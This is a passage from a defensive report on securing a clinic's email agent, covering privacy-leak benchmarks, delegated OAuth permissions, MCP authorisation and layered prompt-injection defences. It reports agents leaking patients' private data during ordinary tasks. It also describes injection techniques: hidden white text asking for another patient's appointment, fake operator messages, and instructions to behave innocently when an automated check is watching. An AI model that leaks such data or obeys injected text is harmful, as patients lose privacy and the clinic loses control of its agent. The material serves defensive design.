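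For the clinic, dividing memory by user matters most, because the worst mistake it can make is to tell one patient about another. This also makes erasure simpler, since staff can delete a patient's entire store. Dividing memory by purpose comes next. Dividing it by case can wait until the clinic knows how often patients have to repeat themselves.

### Contextual integrity

Minimisation limits an agent to the data a task needs, but it doesn't settle whether the task should involve that flow of data at all. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004) addresses this by treating privacy as appropriate flow rather than secrecy. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of people who expect to share medical data with a doctor but don't expect it to reach a bank's loan officer.

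The theory describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information concerns), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). A flow is proper if it fits the norms of the setting in which the person gave the information.

Suppose a patient asks the clinic to confirm to her employer that she attended on Thursday, so that she gets paid leave. The agent's confirmation is a proper flow, but changing any one of the parameters can make it improper:

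| Parameter | In this email | A change that makes the flow improper |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic | A card company that guessed the visit from a payment |
| Recipient | The personnel office | Her whole team, copied into the reply |
| Subject | The patient | A colleague who had an appointment the same day |
| Information type | Date and time of attendance | The doctor's findings |
| Transmission principle | At her written request, for one visit | At the employer's request, without her knowledge |

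Whether the agent may send the date of a visit depends on the other four parameters, so no label on the date itself, such as "secret" or "public", could capture the rule. Testers can also vary the five parameters in the table when writing test emails.

An agent can break a privacy norm without stating the private fact. If it writes to an employer under the heading "Fertility Unit", the employer can infer the reason for an employee's visit even if the letter mentions only the time. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) lists such inferences as one of three ways agents disclose too much. The other two are giving more detail than the task requires and reaching too wide an audience, for instance through a group email.

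### How often agents disclose data when nobody attacks

To measure unprompted disclosure, researchers give an agent an ordinary task without trying to trick it, place private facts near the data it needs, and check whether it discloses those facts.

Early tests mostly asked models to judge whether sharing information was appropriate. CI-Bench (2024), for example, tests text-only models on this in small tasks such as writing emails. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can judge correctly and then act against its own judgement. It prepared 493 cases up to the last step and had each model write the final email or message. When asked, GPT-4 recognised 98% of the information flows as improper, but it leaked information in 26% of its own messages. Those models are long out of date, but later tests still observe what the agent does.

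*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working copies of a forum, a shop and a code-sharing site. Each agent received a chat or an email thread that mixed facts needed for the task with facts that weren't. *AgentDAM* concludes that asking models how they would behave overstates how well they behave in action, but the table behind this claim mistakenly repeats the task completion rates in its column of privacy scores. The privacy scores from the main results support the claim for GPT-4o, which falls from 92% when asked to 64% in action, but not for two Llama models, which score higher in action than when asked.

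The newest tests are harder. Staab and colleagues built PrivacyBench, in which an agent works through four to eight linked tasks with a user's email, calendar and notes while new messages arrive. Each private fact has a list of the people who may know it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, tested agents across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. The results, without any special defence except where stated, are:

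| Test | Tasks | Models | Leaks | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyLens, by Shao and colleagues | 493 final messages | Nine, from 2023 and 2024 | 25.7% for GPT-4 and 38.7% for Llama 3 70B, counting helpful messages only and with a privacy instruction | 2.6 and 2.5 out of 3 |
| AgentDAM, by Zharmagambetov and colleagues | 246 web tasks | Six, from the GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 families | 10% to 46% of tasks | 33% to 48% of tasks completed |
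| AgentLeak, by El Yagoubi and colleagues | 1,000 scenarios, half of them without an attack | Five, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Without an attack, 26.6% in final answers and 69.3% in messages between agents | 78.6% of tasks completed, in the 120-scenario experiment |
| PrivacyBench, by Staab and colleagues | 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences | Six, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.5% to 31.9% of tasks | 0.85 to 0.97 out of 1 |
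| AgentCIScope, by Guo and colleagues | 936 tasks | Twelve agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra | 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks | 93.8% to 99.3% of tasks completed |

None of these rates predicts what would happen at the clinic. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in 10.5% of tasks in PrivacyBench and 94.4% in AgentCIScope, which is deliberately severe. Guo and colleagues worded its instructions to invite oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and included only tasks on which another agent had already leaked.

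An agent can do its task well and still leak personal data. In PrivacyBench, between 86% and 92% of the leaks happened while the agent was doing its task well, so a clinic that tracks only patient satisfaction and correct refunds would miss most of them. Doing the task well may even conflict with protecting privacy. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of workplace agents with violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9%, found a moderate correlation of about 0.4 between how much needed information an agent passed on and how much it leaked.

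The chance of at least one leak also grows with the number of tasks. If an agent leaks in 10.5% of tasks and the tasks are independent, it gets through six of them without a leak only 51% of the time. In testing, Gemini 3.8 Flash got through 53% of sequences without a leak. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than with a single run.

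The software that runs the model also affects how often it leaks data. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code and 43.6% in OpenClaw, another program for running agents. The model company's published results therefore don't apply to the clinic's own system.

Agents protect data usually considered sensitive better than other personal data. In AgentCIScope, the average leak rate was 17.1% for credit card details, 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. Leaked booking details can be dangerous at a clinic, for example, because a violent former husband could use an appointment time to find a patient.

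### Leaks outside the final answer

A tester who reads only the agent's replies will miss many leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a healthcare scheduling agent that returned a faultless appointment confirmation, but had sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent for verification along the way.

Their tests suggest that this is common. In runs without an attack, the final answer leaked data 26.6% of the time, shared memory 46.4% and messages between agents 69.3%. Across all runs, 41.7% had a clean final answer but a leak elsewhere, rising to 62.4% in healthcare scenarios. The 41.7% is a share of all runs, although they present it as the share of violations that a check of final answers would miss. Among runs with a leak, the check would miss about 60%. In a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents also passed unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in 62%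 to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model.

These figures use a strict definition of disclosure, which counts any unneeded field that one agent passes to another, even if both belong to the same organisation and nobody else reads the message. Many privacy officers would call that poor practice rather than disclosure, but messages end up in logs, and an outside company handles the clinic's logs. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may pass on less. Even with better models, a reply that contains no unneeded data is no evidence that the earlier steps were free of it too.

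Lahjouji and Colaco list the places to check: the queries an agent writes, the results it retrieves, the details it passes to tools, its messages to other agents, what it saves to memory, and the final answer. They found no existing test that takes an agent through all its data sources under one privacy policy, so the clinic has to write its own. It could do so as follows:

1. Plant a few private facts about invented patients, as in the erasure test, and write down who may learn each fact.
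2. Write 1,000 ordinary emails from them, with no tricks. Include some that mention relatives and some that ask the agent to be thorough.
3. Run the emails through the whole system, with the same software, memory and settings as the live one.
4. Search all six places for the planted facts, with a person reading a sample for paraphrases.

If no leak appears in 1,000 independent emails, the clinic can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. At 400 emails a day, that could still mean roughly one leak a day. Running 200 emails five times each would need fewer test emails but give weaker evidence, because an email that causes no leak on one run is likely to cause none on the others.

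### What reduces disclosure

The simplest defence is an instruction in the prompt to protect privacy, but the evidence on how well it works conflicts. In AgentDAM, such an instruction cut GPT-4o's leaks from 36% to 8.5% of tasks but also lowered task completion from 45.5% to 41.5%. In PrivacyBench, Staab and colleagues tested an instruction on three models. It changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked slightly more with it.

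The wording probably explains much of the difference. The AgentDAM instruction listed the sensitive categories and included worked examples using the same kind of data as the test, whereas PrivacyBench used a general request. The gain was also mostly on forum posts, which made up 71 of the 89 fewer tasks on which Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that at least one model leaked. On contact forms, which most resemble the clinic's replies, the number fell only from 22 to 16 out of 42. An instruction with examples from the clinic's own mail is worth writing, but the clinic shouldn't count it as a control.

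Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, take the decision away from the model that talks to outsiders. Their design uses two models:

1. The user states a task, such as booking a table.
2. The first model, the minimiser, sees the task and the user's data. It picks the fields the task needs, and it never sees a message from the other party.
3. The second model receives only those fields and holds the conversation.
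4. If the other party asks for something more, the software passes the request to the user, who approves or refuses it.

The design was tested on eight tasks, using invented profiles with 26 fields each. An ordinary agent built on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the private data, but only 45% when the other party invented an emergency. With the minimiser, the agent protected 97% under the same attack, with what the paper calls a small loss of usefulness. The minimiser works because the second model can't reveal data it never received, and this still applies even though the models tested are old.

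The clinic can't copy AirGapAgent's design unchanged, because it assumes that a trusted user states the task, and the clinic's tasks arrive in emails from strangers. If the minimiser reads such an email, the stranger can influence which data it selects. A safer version would have the software sort each email into one of a few fixed types, such as "billing question", and attach a fixed list of fields to each type. An attacker could then at most get the software to choose the wrong list, and the fields would still come from the sender's own record.

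Minimisers also seem to need structured data. Zharmagambetov and colleagues had a model remove unneeded facts from chats and emails before the agent saw them, but the results were unsatisfactory. Choosing among 26 labelled fields is much easier than deciding which part of a sentence to delete.

Defences published in 2026 try to make the agent judge each data flow in context. Before acting, PrivacyFlow makes a plan, rates how sensitive the data are, notes where each item came from and why, and works out what each recipient could deduce by combining it with what they already know. It then carries out the plan, trims it, blocks it or asks the user. With PrivacyFlow, the share of task sequences without any leak rose by 22 to 55 percentage points across the six models.

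The method lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's usefulness score only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.94, but lowered DeepSeek V3.2's from 0.90 to 0.72. It also took almost four times as long on Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.4 asked the user for permission in 89% of tasks, so staff at the clinic would have to approve something in nearly every task. In the experiment, another model played the user and accepted nearly every request. Real people might refuse more often or stop reading the requests. Nothing forces the agent to follow the approved plan, and between 18% and 41% of sequences still contained a leak with the method in use.

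Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, train a separate model on past failures to advise the agent at each step. In simulations, this method preserved privacy in 94.2% of cases, with a helpfulness score of 80.6%. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, train the agents' own models to make privacy judgements and report leak rates up to 12.32% lower, with similar helpfulness. The clinic can't rank these methods against PrivacyFlow, because each team used different tests.

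All of them leave the final decision to a language model. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses information-flow control, in which software outside the agent checks labelled data before it leaves. The paper reports leaks of 0% to 3.3% and usefulness of 72.4%, compared with 75.9% for the most useful alternative. For the clinic, fixed limits on fields and records should come first, because they don't depend on the model's judgement. A contextual check is worth adding for the free text of replies, which a list of fields can't cover.

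### Disagreement about what is appropriate

Contextual integrity depends on norms that people don't always share. One mother may have her son arrange all her appointments, while another would be furious to learn that the clinic had told her son about one. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their cases reflect general norms in the United States, and that privacy concerns differ between individuals and cultural groups.

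Newer tests mostly avoid the difficulty. Guo and colleagues had a language model play three characters, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned, and treated a fact as protected only if all three objected to its disclosure. This is a sensible way to find clear violations, but it leaves out disputed cases, and having one model play three characters isn't equivalent to surveying three people. Models can also produce odd judgments about norms. When Bagdasarian and colleagues used Gemini Ultra to label their data, it labelled holiday preferences as something a job applicant should reveal to a recruiter, on the grounds that the employer might need to plan shifts.

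The objection is strong when applied to building a single privacy standard into a model used worldwide, but it has less force at a clinic. Professional secrecy and the GDPR already determine whether many kinds of information can be shared, such as whether a diagnosis can be sent to an employer without the patient's knowledge. For much of the rest, the clinic can ask the patient. If the registration form includes the question "Who may arrange appointments for you?", the software can check the patient's answer instead of relying on an assumption about cultural norms.

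If a patient doesn't say who else the agent may discuss their appointments with, the agent should discuss them only with the patient. A relative the patient would have approved may then have to make a phone call, but that is a smaller harm than disclosing information the clinic can't take back. This default is hardest on patients who rely on relatives because of illness or language, so staff should ask them in person whom the agent may talk to.

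The clinic can also show a few dozen of its own patients a set of invented replies and ask which ones they would object to. The agent can normally send the kinds of reply that nearly everyone accepts, but it should leave the email to staff when patients disagree about that kind of reply.

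## Giving the agent an identity and narrow permissions

Limits on records and fields work only if the clinic's systems can tell which program is making a request and on whose behalf. Authentication establishes who or what is asking, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. When a receptionist logs in, the record system authenticates her by checking her password, then authorises her to see appointments but not laboratory results.

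### Whose login the agent uses

The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it a receptionist's password. Many organisations instead create a service account, a login that belongs to no particular person, and let several programs share it. The clinic could also give the agent its own identity and have staff grant it delegated access, which is permission to act for a named user within stated limits.

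| Arrangement | What the log shows | What a hijacked agent can reach | How the clinic cuts it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A receptionist's login | The receptionist did it | Everything she can open | Change her password, which interrupts her work too |
| A shared service account | "Automation" did it, for nobody in particular | Whatever any program on the account needs | Disable the account, which stops every program on it |
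| Its own identity with delegated access | The billing agent did it for Marta, a billing clerk | What Marta delegated | Revoke the agent's access and leave Marta's alone |

If an agent uses a receptionist's login and 30 refunds go to the wrong patients over a weekend, neither she nor the clinic can prove whether she or the agent issued them. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, reports that people commonly share their own credentials with agents. It warns that the resulting gaps in accountability matter most for financial transactions and health information. The same problem arises when a receptionist installs an agent on her own computer, even if she never shares a password, because the agent runs under her account.

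Delegated access is the best of the three, but it takes more work to set up. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, says the controls organisations have installed are less fine-grained than people and agents expect. If the clinic's payment system accepts only one master key, the clinic needs to put a small program in front of it that holds the key and enforces the limits.

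### A delegated request, step by step

OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets a program act for a person without having that person's password. At the clinic, it would involve Marta, the agent's software, the clinic's login server and the payment system.

1. The agent's software sends Marta's browser to the login server with a list of the permissions it wants. Marta logs in there, reads that the agent wants to view charges and request refunds, and consents.
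2. The login server returns a one-time code, and the software exchanges it for an access token, a piece of text that works as a temporary key. The software must also present a secret that it created before the login, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
3. The token carries three limits. It expires after a few minutes, its scope lists the kinds of action it permits, and its audience names the system that should accept it.
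4. When the agent is ready to make a refund, its software sends Marta's token and proof of its own identity to the login server and asks for a narrower token. This is token exchange. The new token names Marta as the user and the billing agent as the party acting for her.
5. The payment system checks the token's signature, expiry, audience, scope and both names. It then applies its own rules to the refund.
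6. If Marta leaves or the agent misbehaves, the clinic revokes the access and the login server stops issuing tokens.

Revoking an agent's token may not stop the agent immediately, because many systems check a token's signature without contacting the login server and so accept a revoked token until it expires. A revoked agent can keep working for up to five minutes if its tokens last five minutes, or up to a month if they last 30 days. The software may also hold a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without asking Marta again, so the clinic has to cancel that as well.

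An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it, as the Salesloft Drift thefts showed. NIST recommends short-lived tokens with a narrow scope and a fixed audience. It also points to the DPoP standard, under which the software signs each request with a private key. A thief who copies the token can't use it without that key. The clinic should also keep tokens out of prompts, memory and logs. The software can attach a token to a tool call without passing it to the model.

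At three in the morning, Marta isn't there to delegate anything, so the agent can act under its own identity. It can have permission to sort mail and prepare drafts, while refunds wait until a clerk arrives.

### How the software proves which agent it is

Token exchange requires the agent's software to authenticate itself. If it does this with a password stored in a configuration file, anyone who reads the file can pose as the agent. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, avoids the stored password. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists SPIFFE among the standards that NIST is considering for agents, together with SPIRE, a program that implements it.

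SPIRE checks details of a running program, such as which system account started it and which software package it came from. If the details match an entry that the clinic's IT staff registered, SPIRE gives the program a certificate with a name such as "clinic/billing-agent". A copy of the program on an outsider's laptop would fail this check. The certificate expires within hours, and SPIRE renews it automatically.

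The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) goes further, proposing to tie each agent's short-lived identity to verifiable facts, such as a signature of its current code and model, and to check them at every critical operation. The clinic could do this for the code on its own machines but not for the model, which runs on the model company's servers. It would have to trust the company to report which version answered.

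None of this detects when an agent has been hijacked by email. An agent that follows a stranger's instructions still runs the registered code and has a genuine certificate, so the clinic also has to limit what the agent can do.

### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents connect to their tools through a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of MCP's software kits a month.

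Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current rules, which build on OAuth. If the agent's software contacts a tool server without a token, the server returns error 401, directs the software to the login server and can list the scopes the software needs. The software then obtains a token that names this tool server as its audience. The tool server must reject tokens meant for any other system and must not pass the agent's token on, because a token for one minor tool could otherwise give access to every system behind that tool. A refund tool therefore has to obtain a separate token for the payment system, for example by token exchange, instead of forwarding the agent's token.

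The protocol leaves some important choices to the clinic. Authorisation is optional. Under the specification, tools that run on the agent's own computer should take their credentials from the environment, where the coding assistant described earlier found live passwords. Permissions can also accumulate. When a tool returns error 403 because the token's scope is too narrow, the software is supposed to request the new scope along with those it requested before. This saves repeated logins, but an agent that started the day by reading charges may also be able to issue refunds and edit appointments by the afternoon. The clinic can prevent this by giving the agent a fresh token for each email.

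An MCP scope such as "read charges" also doesn't specify whose charges, so the tool itself has to check the patient.

Asking every employee to consent to every tool would be tedious in a large organisation. The Model Context Protocol blog reports that an extension for managing connections to tools centrally is now stable. Central management saves staff time, but one careless setting by an administrator applies to everybody.

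### The clinic's refund permission

Suppose the clinic charged a patient €40 twice for a visit in March, as charges 5107 and 5108. Marta has approved a refund of the second charge. The agent's software requests a token for this refund alone:

| Part of the token | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| User | Marta, billing clerk | Refunds for staff who have no right to issue them |
| Acting party | Billing agent | Use by another program |
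| Audience | Payment system | Use at the record system |
| Scope | Refund a duplicate charge | New payments or changes to bank details |
| Patient and charge | The patient's number, charge 5108 | Refunds to anyone else |
| Limit | €40 | A larger refund |
| Lifetime | Five minutes, one use | Replay tomorrow |

Ordinary OAuth scopes are too coarse to specify the patient, the charge and the amount. NIST mentions an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, which can carry these details. As with queries, the software supplies the patient's number, so the model can't change it.

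The payment system then refuses the refund unless all of the following are true:

- The token is valid, and Marta may still issue refunds.
- Charge 5108 belongs to the patient in the token.
- Another paid charge exists for the same visit and the same amount, and the clinic has refunded neither.
- The refund equals the charge and is no more than €100.
- The money goes back to the card that paid.
- The agent's refunds for the day, including this one, total no more than €500.

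Under these rules, a hijacked agent could do little except return money that the clinic already owes. An impostor who writes as the patient gains nothing, because the money goes to the patient's card. The daily total limits the loss when the other rules fail, for example when a billing code makes two separate blood tests look like one test charged twice.

### Why an instruction is no substitute

The clinic could instead write "refund only small sums" in the agent's instructions. The model would then have to decide what counts as small, and the sender of an email might argue that €900 is small for a hospital. If each email gets a fresh session, the model also has no record of earlier refunds. An attacker who obtained €40 from each of 400 emails in a day would collect €16,000.

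Training can make models follow such instructions more reliably. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), the share of successful attacks on a small Llama model fell from 4.2% to zero on some easy test tasks after further training. But the retrained model completed only 28% of its tasks under attack, and other attacks might still succeed. The payment system, by contrast, compares two numbers, so a persuasive email can't change the result.

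### Permissions written for each task

The clinic can write refund rules by hand because refunds are predictable. A general office assistant gets less predictable requests, so researchers have tried to generate its permissions automatically. They aim for least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs.

Much of this research uses *AgentDojo* (2024), a collection of simulated tasks in which tool results may contain an attacker's instructions. It measures how often an agent completes tasks without an attack, how often it completes them correctly under attack, and how often the attacker's goal is met (the attack success rate).

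Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, check every tool call against a list of rules:

1. A language model reads the user's task and writes rules that name the permitted tools and the permitted values for their parameters.
2. Ordinary software blocks any tool call that no rule allows.
3. When a tool returns new information, the language model may propose new rules.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether the new rules would allow more than the old ones. Narrower rules take effect at once, and wider ones need approval.

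In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list from a colleague, which involves summarising recent emails and posting the summary to a chat. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the software blocks the agent's attempt to forward the inbox, and the agent still posts the summary.

In tests by Shi and colleagues, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. Agents completed about as many tasks as before on both. These results are for a careless user who approves every request for wider permissions. When a person reviewed the rules, the rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. A simpler defence that removed whole tools regardless of their parameters stopped fewer attacks and blocked more legitimate work. For the clinic,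 this supports limiting a refund's amount and recipient as well as access to the refund tool.

Progent's gains are smaller on models that already resist attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4, it reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. Progent doesn't cover attacks that only change what the agent writes, such as by inserting a false statement in a permitted reply.

Progent, like AirGapAgent, assumes that the task comes from a trusted user, so a stranger's email to the clinic could influence the permissions. The clinic should instead write one set of rules for each type of task in advance. Shi and colleagues found that rules written by hand reduced attack success on ASB to zero.

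A specific task such as "Refund charge 5108" is also safer than an open-ended one such as "deal with this email". *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates attacks instead of using a fixed set, tested an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash on banking tasks. Its attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the user left the choice of action open, and in 13.9% when the user specified the task fully.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) restricts the agent through seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. The agent runs in a sealed compartment connected only to the functions its task needs. The experiments include a script that acts as an attacker with full control of the agent, who could bypass any check inside the agent's own program. But a connection to the refund function doesn't by itself limit the refund amount, so the payment system would still need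 its rules.

### Chains of agents

An agent may pass part of its work to another agent. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that a single task can draw on several people's authority and use subagents whose permissions derive from the first agent's. If each agent passes its own token to the next, the last and least important agent in the chain has the same permissions as the first.

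Permissions should shrink at each step instead. Suppose the billing agent asks a second agent to compare the two March charges:

| Who acts | Charges it can read | Refunds it can issue | Token expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | All | Up to €500 | At the end of her shift |
| Billing agent, for Marta | One patient's | One charge, up to €40 | 10:05 |
| Comparing agent, for the billing agent | Two | None | 10:02 |

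A token exchange can record the whole chain, so that the log shows Marta, the billing agent and the comparing agent. OAuth allows the login server to issue a new token with broader permissions than the old one, so the clinic has to configure the server to refuse requests for broader tokens. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a standard still in development that is meant to carry the original limits along the chain. Revoking the billing agent's access should also cancel every token derived from it.

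Narrowing a subagent's permissions doesn't stop it from getting another agent to act for it. The comparing agent can't issue refunds, but if a hidden instruction in a payment note takes it over, it can report that the patient is owed €400, and the billing agent may then issue the refund. This is another example of the confused deputy problem. The billing agent has to treat the report as untrusted content, and the payment system has to check the charges independently.

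*Bounded Agents* (2026) presents a system called APC that controls delegation in such chains. In a comparison on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against either APC or Progent. Under attack, agents completed 58.8% of banking tasks and 86.7% of office tasks with APC, and 59.7% and 88.5% with Progent. The differences are small, and each figure comes from only two runs. The separate test of live enforcement left out attacks that need no tool call, so it doesn't measure how either system handles a misleading report like the one above.

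### When a person must approve

The clinic plans to have staff approve everything except routine appointment changes in the agent's first release. Later it could drop approval for actions confined by fixed rules, such as refunding an exact duplicate payment to the original card. A person should still approve any action that the clinic can't undo, that sends personal data to a new recipient, or that exceeds a limit. The agent's requests for wider permissions also need approval, because a hijacked agent would make them too.

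The approval screen should take its facts from the tool call and the clinic's own records. If the agent writes the summary, it may describe a €400 refund as a €40 one. Marta needs to see something like: "Refund €40 to the card ending 4417. Patient: Ana Ortega. Duplicate of charge 5107, same visit. Sender's address matches the record." The agent's explanation can appear below, labelled as written by the agent. The approval should apply only to the exact values shown, so any later change to the amount or the card cancels it.

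Pindrop, which sells faked-voice detection, adds that an attacker could imitate the approver on a phone or video call. Marta should therefore approve refunds on a screen she has logged in to, and the clinic should not accept spoken approval.

NIST compares habitual approval with attacks in which a thief who already has a password sends the owner repeated login requests until the owner taps "approve". The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how often staff approve an agent's harmful requests. There is better data on browser warnings. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million warnings and found that people continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, but only about a quarter of its malware and phishing warnings. So people don't ignore every warning, and a warning's design and frequency probably matter.

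How often an agent asks for approval depends heavily on its design. With Progent, 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, whereas PrivacyFlow led GPT-5.4 to ask for permission in 89% of tasks. The two percentages measure different things, but both suggest that a clinic should find out how often its agent will interrupt staff before relying on their attention. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a whole sequence of actions at once. This reduces interruptions, provided the software stops the agent when it departs from the plan.

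The clinic could test how well its staff review refund requests by planting 20 faulty ones among a month's genuine requests, with the payment system set to refuse the planted ones. If staff approve six of the 20, their review catches about 70% of such faults, and the clinic shouldn't count staff approval as a strong safeguard.

MCP lets a tool ask the user for input during a task. NIST warns that a tool could use this to ask for a password, so the clinic should have the software block such requests and tell staff never to type a password into the agent's window.

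### NIST's identity project

No finished official guide explains how to combine all these parts. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues published a draft concept paper for a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds and documents example systems. In it, they ask how to identify agents, manage their keys, link their actions to a person, keep tamper-proof logs, and limit the damage from prompt injection. They also ask how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, the problem Progent is designed to solve.

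Comments closed on 2 April, and NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Writing for the password company 1Password, DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026) argue in *NIST and AI agents* that agent identity is several problems, including identification, enrolment and authentication. Pindrop wants NIST to verify that the person who delegates authority is real. Both points are sensible, though each company sells or is developing products that address the problem it describes.

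According to NCCoE's page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project is still collecting comments, now on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the page now uses.) The centre has published a summary of the responses but not yet a project description. Booth (2026) continued the agency's blog series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The most concrete result for the clinic is a related document, the guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse that NIST (2026) finalised in September.

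The project will at first cover only agents inside an organisation, not those from untrusted outside sources, such as a patient's personal AI assistant that logs in to the clinic's web form with the patient's password. NIST admits that organisations may struggle to tell such an agent from a human. The clinic should therefore assume that some "patients" on the form are programs, and should not let a logged-in patient do anything that would be dangerous at a program's speed, such as booking 50 slots in a minute.

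### Access tests

A tester can check most of these permissions without the model, by sending requests straight to the tools. This is faster than writing emails, and it shows whether the limits hold even if an attacker controls everything the model does. The tests use invented patients on a copy of the system:

| Test | What the tester does | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-patient request | Asks for patient B's charges with a token for patient A | Error 403, and no data about B in the reply |
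| Expired token | Reuses a token after its lifetime has ended | Error 401 |
| Revoked user | Disables Marta's account and retries every 30 seconds | No new tokens, and every request fails within five minutes |
| Wrong audience | Presents a token for the record system to the payment system | Error 401 |
| Escalation by scope | Requests a refund with a token that only allows reading | Error 403 |
| Escalation by amount | Changes €40 to €400 after Marta's approval | The payment system refuses, and no money moves |
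| Escalation through a subagent | Requests a refund token as the comparing agent | The login server refuses |
| Stolen token | Copies a token to another machine without its signing key | Error 401 |

Before each test, the tester should send a valid request and confirm that it succeeds. Otherwise, a payment system that is switched off would pass every test. The tester should also read the database log afterwards, because a tool may return an error after making the change.

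The cross-patient test also needs to include a request for a patient who doesn't exist. If the clinic's system returns "access denied" for a real patient and "not found" for an invented name, anyone with a valid token can find out who is a patient by trying names.

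## Defending the agent against malicious instructions

The clinic runs its access tests as if an attacker controlled everything the model does. Attackers usually gain that control through prompt injection. Some defences make hostile text less likely to deceive the model, and others limit what a deceived model can do.

### One hostile email, step by step

Suppose a registered patient writes to ask about a double charge. In white text below his question, he tells the agent to look up Ana Ortega's next appointment and send it to an address the clinic has never seen. The clinic has several chances to stop him:

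1. When the email arrives, the mail server can convert it to plain text, which makes the hidden part visible to staff. A filter can hold back messages that look like attacks.
2. The agent's software puts the email into a prompt and can mark it there as untrusted.
3. The model reads the prompt. If its training has taught it to ignore instructions in such text, it answers the billing question and does nothing else.
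4. If the model obeys, it has to add a step that looks up another patient. Software that fixed the plan before the model read the email won't run that step.
5. The query tool takes the patient number from the sender's address, so it can return only his own record.
6. If the agent has Ana's appointment anyway, perhaps from a badly divided memory, a flow check compares the data in the draft with the recipient and blocks the reply.
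7. The mail server accepts only recipients whose addresses appear on a patient's record, so it rejects the outside address.
8. When the agent saves notes on the case, the software accepts only a short list of facts. The hidden instruction therefore can't return in a later session.

Up to step 3, the outcome depends on how a filter or model reacts to the attacker's wording, which he can keep changing. From step 4 onwards, the defences work the same way whatever he writes, provided the clinic has built them correctly.

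### Forms of hostile text

Crude attacks tell the model to disregard its instructions. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, give examples of subtler ones:

- Text that imitates a message from the system's operator.
- A harmful action presented as something the agent must do before it can finish the user's task.
- A note about office policy that contains nothing obviously hostile.
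- A new definition of a word in the task, which changes the work while the answer keeps its expected form.
- An instruction to behave innocently if the reader is an automated check.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people. For example, an email to the clinic might claim that a surgeon urgently needs a patient's results sent to a private address. This could fool a new receptionist as well as an agent, and a filter that checks for commands to a machine would miss it because the email contains none.

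The hostile text may also have arrived long before the task it disrupts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test attack on the company's browser agent, which began with a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. At the clinic, such text could wait in several places:

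| Place | Who can put it there | When the agent reads it | A useful limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old email | Anyone | When it searches the mailbox | Open only the current thread |
| Uploaded letter or payment note | Patients and payers | Whenever it opens that record | Keep free text out of billing tasks |
| Agent's memory | Anyone whose email it has summarised | In any later session that uses the note | Save fixed fields, and keep the untrusted mark |
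| Tool description | The tool's supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier | In every session | Compare the text with the approved version |

A tool description states what a tool does and when the model should use it. Lahjouji and Colaco observe that tools increasingly arrive as third-party packages with their own instructions. If a supplier adds an instruction to copy patients' names into every call, the attack affects emails from honest patients as well.

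### Training, marking and filtering

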